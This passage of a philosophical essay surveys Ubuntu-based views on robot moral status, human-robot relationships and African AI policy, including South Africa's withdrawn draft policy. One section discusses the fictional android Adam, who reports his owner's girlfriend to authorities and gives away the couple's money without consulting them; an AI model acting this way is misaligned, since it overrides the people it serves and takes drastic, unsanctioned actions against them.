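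Metz gives full moral status to beings that can be both subjects and objects of communal relationships, and partial status to beings that can only be objects. A capacity is what a being could do without a change in its nature, so people keep it while asleep, drunk or choosing to be selfish. Metz also holds that large differences in capacity can produce differences in status. He accepts that extreme psychopaths and people with severe mental disabilities therefore rank below other humans. He still ranks them above animals, because human beings are better able to include them in a "we".

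Metz's article gives a clear test of moral status that can be applied to machines, though it does not discuss them. Only something whose life can go better or worse can be an object of communal relationship, which is why rocks and knives have no moral status. A robot with no well-being of its own would also lack moral status, however much its owner loved it.

Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei, philosophers in the United States and Ghana, put much more weight on what a being does. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), they argue that moral status depends on the capacity to relate to others and on how far someone exercises it in morally excellent relationships. Like Mhlambi, they hold that someone can lose personhood through bad conduct. They explain their view using two robots from recent novels.

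In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is an "artificial friend" to a sick girl, Josie. Josie's mother has already lost one child and secretly plans for Klara to replace Josie if she dies. Klara decides that this could never work, because what was special about Josie was "inside those who loved her". Jecker and colleagues apply the same thought to Klara. They argue that she is a person because she is loyal and kind, does her job well, and comes to be cherished by the family, whether or not she is sentient (able to feel). In support, they cite the duties that African traditions recognise to ancestors, who they say are not sentient. The comparison is doubtful, because people who honour ancestors commonly think that ancestors can be pleased or angry.

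Jecker and colleagues conclude that Adam, the sentient and brilliant android in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, was not a person, because he showed no mercy or loyalty and could not join a human community. Adam's owner, Charlie, lives off the money that Adam makes on the markets. When Adam learns that Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda, lied in court to convict a man who had raped her closest friend, he reports her, and she goes to prison. He also gives the couple's money to charity, which wrecks their plan to adopt a small boy. Charlie kills him with a hammer. Jecker and colleagues add that Adam was not a mere object either, and that Charlie was wrong to attack him.

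Metz's theory might well reverse both verdicts. Adam can suffer, and if he can also sympathise and act for others, he has full moral status however badly he treated Miranda. Klara has full status only if she really has sympathy and a life that can go well or badly, rather than just behaving as though she does.

The end of Ishiguro's novel supports Metz's view. Klara is left in a junkyard once her work for the family is done. If her standing came from her place in the family, it is unclear how much of it remains when she most needs it. Jecker and colleagues could reply that her past conduct still counts. But an equally kind robot that nobody ever bought would have no such record, and it is hard to see why anyone should be freer to scrap that robot than Klara.

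### The forced choice

Jecker and colleagues consider a case in which someone can save either Josie, a human, or Klara, a robot. They say that both humans and robots should save the human, other things being equal. They hold this view even for Klara-Q+, an imaginary robot that relates to Josie better than any human could. Their reason is that people inevitably judge moral status from a human standpoint. If the human were someone like Hitler, they would save Klara instead.

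They argue that people already think this way, citing the bomb-disposal robots that American soldiers used in Iraq. Soldiers gave damaged robots medals and funerals, but readily sent robots to face explosives in place of people. We learn little about Klara from this, because those robots could not hold a conversation, let alone be a friend, and so should go first under almost any theory. The funerals are more instructive, because they show how easily people become attached to a machine that cannot relate to them at all.

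John-Stewart Gordon replied in *The African Relational Account of Social Robots: a Step Back?* (2022). He objects to the grounds given for robot personhood but not to the idea itself, and says in a note that robots like those in the novels would probably be entitled to moral and legal personhood. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei answer three of his criticisms in *Two Steps Forward* (2022).

One disagreement is about intelligence, which in their view matters morally only when it serves social life. Gordon says that a machine's intelligence is never confined to one domain and improves everything the machine does. They answer that this may be true but doesn't affect their claim. They are right, because how widely a machine applies its intelligence is an engineering question and doesn't settle whether intelligence by itself is enough for moral status.

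Gordon's argument about Adam is stronger. He thinks Adam did the right thing, because lying is wrong "from an impersonal moral standpoint", and that a theory that denies Adam personhood for doing it is "deeply wrong". Jecker and colleagues respond that Miranda lied out of loyalty, and that Adam knowingly ruined his family without talking it over with them. They also call the man she convicted a murderer, although in their first article the friend took her own life after the rape.

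One can agree that Adam was merciless and still reject their conclusion. A woman who reports her brother's fraud to the police may also leave a family penniless and heartbroken. People might call her disloyal, but nobody should conclude that she has a weaker claim to life. To answer this objection, they have to argue that Adam lacked the capacity for close ties, not merely that he acted badly. That argument is much closer to Metz's view, and their main evidence that Adam lacked this capacity is how he acted.

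Gordon also objects to the forced choice. He finds it arbitrary to prefer a robot to Hitler but not to someone who has killed fewer people, and he considers it speciesist to save the human when human and robot score equally as persons. Jecker and colleagues reply that the number of victims isn't decisive, and that the robot Klara is a person while people who commit genocide are not. When human and robot score equally, they prefer the human because "we are human", which connects us to other human beings. Visitors from another planet would not have that reason.

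Neither part of the reply fits well with the rest of their theory. Robots aren't human, so they too would lack this reason, but the first article tells them to save humans. And if persons come before non-persons, Klara should come before a newborn baby, since on their theory human beings become persons only gradually. The authors could answer that humans are bound to the baby by a "tie of birth", the philosopher Jeff McMahan's phrase. This would justify saving the baby first, but on the basis of an actual tie that doesn't depend on conduct, and Hitler had that tie too.

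### Could AI meet Metz's standard?

Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, distinguishes two uses of "person". One is a term of praise, as when President Kaunda of Zambia called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person". The other, which matters for AI, marks the threshold for full moral status. Wareham rejects the view that only members of the human species can cross that threshold, because it gives no reason why species should matter. He argues that AI could in principle cross it even on Metz's theory, which seems to count against AI because it bases every being's moral status on its relations with humans.

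Wareham first considers whether AI could be a subject. Critics say that a machine could only simulate sympathy, but he gives two reasons to accept a convincing appearance of it. One is that denying moral status to beings that have it, as slave owners did, is worse than granting it to beings that don't, as the ancient Egyptians may have done with cats. He also thinks a mere simulator is infeasible in practice, citing a calculation that an unthinking device able to pass for human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe.

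That calculation applies to a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. Language models don't work like that, and they now produce fluent expressions of sympathy on ordinary computers. A sympathetic manner is therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than Wareham supposed when he first published the argument in 2021, though this doesn't prove that the models feel nothing.

His point about the consequences of error also needs qualifying. Wrongly treating a chatbot as a person would do harm if someone saved it instead of an animal that can suffer, or gave it the time that a lonely parent needed.

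On whether AI could be an object of communal relationship, Wareham points out that people already treat robots as companions and that audiences sympathise with the artificial characters in *Blade Runner*, *Westworld* and *Chappie*. Human actors play the characters in the first two, so the robot companions are better evidence. But they show only that people can include a machine in a "we", and Metz also requires that people be able to benefit or harm it. Wareham's conclusion still holds up as a conditional claim. If a machine really could care about others and had a life that could go well or badly, nothing in Metz's theory would exclude it for being made of silicon.

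### What machines do to the people who relate to them

In *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, Cindy Friedman (2022) asks how relationships with robots affect people. She starts from the idea that people have a duty to become fully human, which they do through relationships of equality, reciprocity and solidarity with other people. Current humanoid robots cannot offer any of these, because they only imitate feeling. Her example is Chuck, a Texan in a 2019 documentary who goes on road trips and drinks his morning coffee with a robot called Harmony. People have limited time for relationships, so the more of it Chuck spends with Harmony, the fewer chances he has to become a better person.

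Friedman considers the counterexample of Kaspar, a robot designed to help autistic children become more open to other people. She replies that the children's later relationships with people help them become fully human, and that the robot is only a means to those relationships. She also notes that Kaspar's developers worry it could have the opposite effect if children find the robot more comfortable than people.

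Her emphasis on reciprocity seems too strong. Someone who nurses a parent with advanced dementia may get nothing back and still become a much better person. Harmony's inability to return care perhaps matters less than its lack of any need for care, which means Chuck can neglect the robot for a month without letting anyone down. Friedman's worry about time is more convincing, but it depends on what the robot replaces, and a widower with no visitors may have no human company to replace.

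In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Rennie Naidoo (2026) argues that confiding in chatbots and seeking comfort from them may accustom people to one-sided relationships, without the mutual recognition and shared vulnerability that ubuntu requires. On public policy, Naidoo warns of "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while others still deal with people.

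A public clinic with no counsellor might offer distressed patients a chatbot, while private patients in the same city see a counsellor. The clinic's patients may be better off this year, but the chatbot also makes it easier for the health department never to hire a counsellor. The poor would then have lost something, even though no individual patient could point to the loss. A utilitarian could also object if the patients recover more slowly. Naidoo's objection would remain even if they recovered equally well, because it concerns who gets to be heard by another human being.

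Naidoo accepts that designers can build systems that support communities in ways compatible with ubuntu, but thinks it a mistake to treat the AI itself as having ubuntu. The proposal in Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022) may be compatible with this view. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared way of life, and says the same is true of robots. Western companies design companion robots for lonely individuals. An "Ubuntu robot" might be exactly the same machine, but it would have a role in a family or community and take its goals from the group.

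The two are more alike than they seem, because Coeckelbergh is describing how people use a robot, and he admits that his label could mislead by drawing attention to the robot itself. He thinks the West needs such robots more than Africa does. He also acknowledges that a Western writer risks appropriating Ubuntu, and he wants people from Ubuntu cultures to have a say in how designers interpret it.

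It is less clear who speaks for the group. A robot that reminds a grandmother to take her pills could also alert her neighbours when she hasn't been out for two days, so that someone checks on her. Many families would call that care. But if her sons arranged it without asking her, it would be surveillance. It would also be unfriendly by Metz's standard, since sharing a way of life means making such decisions with her.

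## Ubuntu in UNESCO and African AI policy

Officials who write Ubuntu into a policy have to decide what it requires and who must comply, even if philosophers can leave open who speaks for a group. Since 2021 the idea has entered a UNESCO recommendation, a resolution of Africa's human rights commission, the African Union's AI strategy and a draft South African policy. None of these documents legally binds the companies that build AI.

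### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. One of its values is living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Paragraphs 22 and 23 stress harmony, solidarity and people's ties with each other and with nature, but do not name Ubuntu. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, quotes Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who sat on the expert group that drafted the text. She writes that the drafters added the clause to bring in Ubuntu, along with Buddhism, Taoism and other Eastern thought. Six of the group's 24 members came from Africa.

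Because the clause was written to express three traditions, it contains little that is specific to any of them, and a government could follow it without having heard of Ubuntu. Yilma criticizes the drafters for simply stating that humans are interconnected without giving the idea any context. The wording still matters because 46 African states have endorsed the Recommendation.

Dorine van Norren, a researcher at Leiden University, compared UNESCO's preparatory work with Ubuntu while UNESCO was still consulting on the text. *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020) starts from a 2019 study by UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science. The commission wanted African countries to develop AI policies by "drawing on endogenous cultures, values and knowledge". Van Norren thought the wider debate was undermining that aim, because people assumed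 that human rights would automatically cover African ethics. She reads Ubuntu as favouring openness toward fellow group members over individual privacy, sharing over competition, and consensus over representative democracy. She also cites a 2019 survey of AI guidelines in which solidarity appeared in fewer documents than any of the other ten values.

UNESCO moved toward Ubuntu in that it now includes solidarity among its values, but solidarity is a part of Ubuntu that hardly anyone opposes. A clause favoring group openness over privacy would have forced governments to choose between Ubuntu and their own data protection laws. According to van Norren, it is not known how hard South Africa pressed for Ubuntu in the talks.

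### The African Commission and the African Union

In Resolution 473 of 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, called on states to give serious consideration to African "values, norms and ethics" when they write rules for AI. It did so partly to correct epistemic injustice, the discounting of what people know because of who they are. The preamble names Ubuntu, along with a communitarian ethos and freedom from domination and discrimination. A footnote defines Ubuntu as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other".

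Yilma objects that the list counts Ubuntu twice, since Ubuntu is already a communitarian ethos, and that freedom from discrimination is not especially African. A bigger weakness than the overlap is that the commission asks states only to consider Ubuntu. A state could consider it seriously, then copy another country's guidelines, and still have done what the commission asked.

The commission also promised a study that would lead to guidelines. It published a draft in April 2025 and gave the public a month to comment. The draft describes Ubuntu as a framework that captures interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect, but leaves African states and "stakeholders" to work out which values AI should embody. Yilma, who read the draft as his article went to press, points out that if "African stakeholders" means companies, the term excludes the foreign companies that critics mostly blame.

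The African Union came closer to defining an African ethics of AI in early 2024, when its expert panel on emerging technologies published a white paper with a passage on "defining African AI ethics". However, the panel also wanted states to write UNESCO's Recommendation into national law. The strategy that the Union's foreign ministers adopted that July contains no such definition. It sets a goal of producing ethics guidelines suited to Africa by 2030 that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality".

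Yilma thinks the word "respect" suggests restraint, as if AI threatened African values and those values had nothing to contribute to the rules. That reading is plausible, but the description of Ubuntu seems a worse problem. It puts the community before the individual, a priority that Menkiti and Gyekye disagreed about. Officials could cite it against a woman who doesn't want her village to see her medical records. Metz would reject it, because on his theory a community that subordinates one of its members is failing at communal relationship. It would be better for whoever writes the guidelines to replace that description first.

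### Five national strategies

Yilma also looked for Ubuntu or any other indigenous ethic in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found none in four of them. Mauritius concentrated on economic benefits and used the policies of Western countries as its benchmark. Egypt left ethics to a later charter, which described it as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to distribute OECD and UNESCO guidance to developers. Rwanda promised its own practical guidelines, which had not appeared when Yilma wrote.

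The exception is Benin, whose 2023 strategy calls for monitoring AI systems with regard to "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity, alongside familiar principles such as fairness. Yilma takes this as an indirect echo of Ubuntu. Even this indirect echo is doubtful, because people, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five headings under which the United Nations presents its Sustainable Development Goals, and Benin's drafters may well have been referring to those goals instead.

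Five strategies are a small sample for a continent of 55 countries. Yilma chose them because they were the only ones published in English, which excluded Algeria and Senegal. None of the five countries is on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu is most established, so their strategies were unlikely to draw on it much. Yilma partly answers this objection by pointing out that South Africa led the work on a 2021 blueprint for African AI strategies that contains no trace of Ubuntu.

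His conclusion still goes too far. He writes that, except in Benin's case, Ubuntu is "not referenced or implied" in the national and continental initiatives, but he has already quoted the African Union's strategy, which names it. The article's abstract uses the word "rarely" instead, which fits his evidence.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

A year after Yilma's study, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which does name Ubuntu. The word appears on two of the 86 pages, both in a section on cultural preservation and international integration. The department calls Ubuntu "a beacon and a lens" and the guide for AI policy on dignity, fairness and social equity. This passage sits between plans for real-time translation and for research on African-language models.

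The officials leave Ubuntu out of their principles of responsible AI, which they list in a different section. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability, the same six that Microsoft publishes as its own. South Africa's 2011 white paper on foreign policy is a precedent. Van Norren found that it had a one-page preamble on Ubuntu but did not apply the idea consistently in the rest of the document.

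Some of the draft's measures would have suited an Ubuntu policy quite well, though the officials did not present them that way. It proposed giving consumers the option of dealing with a human "where feasible". This could help with Naidoo's fear that poorer people will be left with machines, but a clinic with no counsellor could always say that a human wasn't feasible. The officials also wanted people with disabilities directly involved in discussions of AI meant to help them.

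The draft's position on data is inconsistent. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wanted to prevent "colonial-era data extraction practices", but it also held that local personal data must be treated as "a public good", partly because of the market intelligence it provides. A developer could use the public-good claim to justify much of the extraction the department wanted to prevent. A worked-out account of Ubuntu might have helped, because it would have had to explain what people owe one another when they share data.

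The draft lasted sixteen days before communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April. An internal inquiry had confirmed that its reference list included fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The news outlet News24 had found the fictitious sources, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes them to AI hallucination. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and ministers want the reworked policy to set national standards on the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

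In July the government decided to supply guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). As of October, the new draft was expected to reach cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The public will not see it until cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*), so it is not publicly known whether Ubuntu is still in it. If sectors do write their own strategies, health officials and police commanders may decide what Ubuntu means for AI, and they will want more practical guidance than a general ideal.

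### Yilma's three objections

Yilma doubts that Ubuntu can provide a basis for AI governance. He argues that Ubuntu has no clear set of principles, gives developers no way to derive design decisions from it, and is not shared across Africa.

He considers the principles in a 2022 proposal by Gwagwa and co-authors, who name solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus as ideals of Ubuntu. He finds these generic and sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is indigenous to Africa. The objection about origins matters only to someone who wants an ethic that nobody else has. Fairness is also generic. Lawyers and engineers have made it usable by arguing for decades about how to test for it, but hardly anyone has done the same for hospitality.

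At least some of the four values can be applied to AI policy. Nhemachena and colleagues' reading of hospitality would let a country admit foreign AI companies on condition that they leave its people's data under local control. Consensus could mean that residents must agree before officials buy a system, as in the case of Sipho's township. Harmony is harder to apply, and riskier, because a government can accuse any critic of disturbing it.

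Yilma's second objection is that a developer cannot tell from "a person is a person through others" how to change a design. Engineers have methods for building values into technology, but they need the values specified fairly precisely. Some writers call Ubuntu an ideology, while others call it an ethic or a worldview, and the proverb became its standard description only in the early 1990s. These are objections to the proverb. Metz agreed that it couldn't settle cases, which is why he looked for a principle. Yilma cites Metz on which ideas count as African but does not test his principle on a design problem.

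The third objection is the strongest. Even supporters concede that Ubuntu is mainly southern African, and Metz's definition of African ethics excludes the Arab north, about a dozen members of the African Union. Yilma doubts that Ubuntu has much influence even in South Africa. He cites attacks on African migrants, the argument that modern life has displaced Ubuntu, and Christian Gade's finding that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission made no conscious attempt to use it.

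The attacks on migrants don't show that Ubuntu is wrong, since people can fail to live by a good principle, but they do weaken the case for including it in a continental text as a way to represent Africans. Egyptians have little more reason to feel represented by Ubuntu than by the OECD. Ubuntu fits better in South Africa's policy. The African Union's guidelines could include it alongside other traditions, which the phrase "values such as Ubuntu" at least allows.

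### Attempts at working rules

In the blog post that the University of Cape Town's Ethics Lab republished in 2025, the author also criticizes writers for asserting Ubuntu without applying it, but acknowledges some exceptions. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, writing about sustainable AI, object to patriarchal readings of Ubuntu and show how mines and electronic waste sites, both part of AI's supply chain, can displace women who farm and care for families. They see shifting these harms onto Africa as a breach of solidarity as well as a failure of regulation. The blogger admires their work but thinks it says too little about procedure.

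Procedure is what Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, try to provide. They argue that trust in AI is a moral relationship between people, so a developer cannot earn it merely by passing an audit. They propose four principles:

- *Communitarianism* gives the affected community a part in the main decisions.
- *Respect for others* protects everyone's dignity, whatever their capacity for reasoning.
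- *Integrity* means doing what is right even where the law doesn't require it.
- *Design publicity* means explaining openly why a system works as it does and what values its makers built in.

They then apply the principles to the stages of software development. Their medical example is software that helps doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers would first agree on a goal, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without worse outcomes for patients. The community would help choose the data and check whether the developers really need sensitive items such as past prescriptions. Together they would define success, perhaps as a fall in inappropriate use with no added delay in treatment, and watch for side effects such as doctors tiring of alerts. After launch, a committee representing all these groups would review the system, and developers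 could return to an earlier version if an update made it worse.

This largely answers Yilma's objection about design, because a project manager could schedule most of it. It is an illustration rather than a trial, so it can't show that patients would trust the result. Much of it is also good participatory design, which developers elsewhere practise without mentioning Ubuntu. Amugongo and colleagues accept that their principles may overlap with others. Their most distinctive proposal is "collective informed consent", in which the community approves a system and individuals also sign a consent form.

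The University of Cape Town post describes a similar idea for addressing data extraction. Some writers want a data commons based on Ubuntu, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource and companies cannot treat it as a commodity. They argue that one person's data usually reveals something about others, so one person's permission can't justify everything a company does with it.

### Consent to data about relatives

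Genetic data shows the problem with purely individual consent. Suppose Zodwa joins a hospital study that is training software to predict cancer from DNA, and her sample contains an inherited variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Her sister Nomsa, who has not signed anything, has roughly an even chance of carrying it too. Under individual consent, the hospital needs only Zodwa's signature.

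Amugongo and colleagues suggest combining community vetting with detailed control by each patient over the reuse of her data. This is better than a relational rule that gives every relative a veto, which would let a brother who distrusts hospitals stop Zodwa from learning that she is in danger. Under the combined approach, Zodwa alone would decide whether to take part, and she could refuse later uses without losing treatment. But before the study began, a panel of patients and local people would decide what the hospital may do with findings about families. The panel could forbid the hospital from calculating Nomsa's risk from Zodwa's DNA or passing either woman's risk to an insurer. Zodwa couldn't waive any such limits, because they would also protect Nomsa.

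The rule would also have to cover what relatives may be told. Van Norren says that Ubuntu's openness to group members extends to medicine, which suggests that Nomsa should hear about the variant. That seems right, since she could then go for screening. But the same sample might reveal that the man who raised Zodwa is not her biological father, and telling the family could do great harm and help nobody. Metz's idea of solidarity separates the two cases better than a general preference for openness, because it makes the relative's own good the reason for telling her. If Zodwa refuses to tell Nomsa about the variant, the hospital faces the kind of conflict between relationships that Metz left unresolved in 2007, and lawmakers would have to settle it.

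A liberal could justify much of this rule by Nomsa's own right to privacy. The relational rule goes further when the harm falls on a group. Suppose 300 people from a small language community join the study, and the software finds that the community has a higher than average risk. An insurer then raises premiums for everyone who speaks the language. The hospital has leaked nobody's record and all 300 people consented, yet thousands of others pay more. Collective consent would have given the community a chance to refuse the study or bar insurers from using its results.

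It would also give considerable power to whoever sits on the panel. If the hospital asked only the local elders, a group of older men might set the terms for research on breast cancer. Mensah and van Wynsberghe's criticism of patriarchal readings applies directly here, so a law on collective consent would need to guarantee women like Zodwa and Nomsa seats on the panel.
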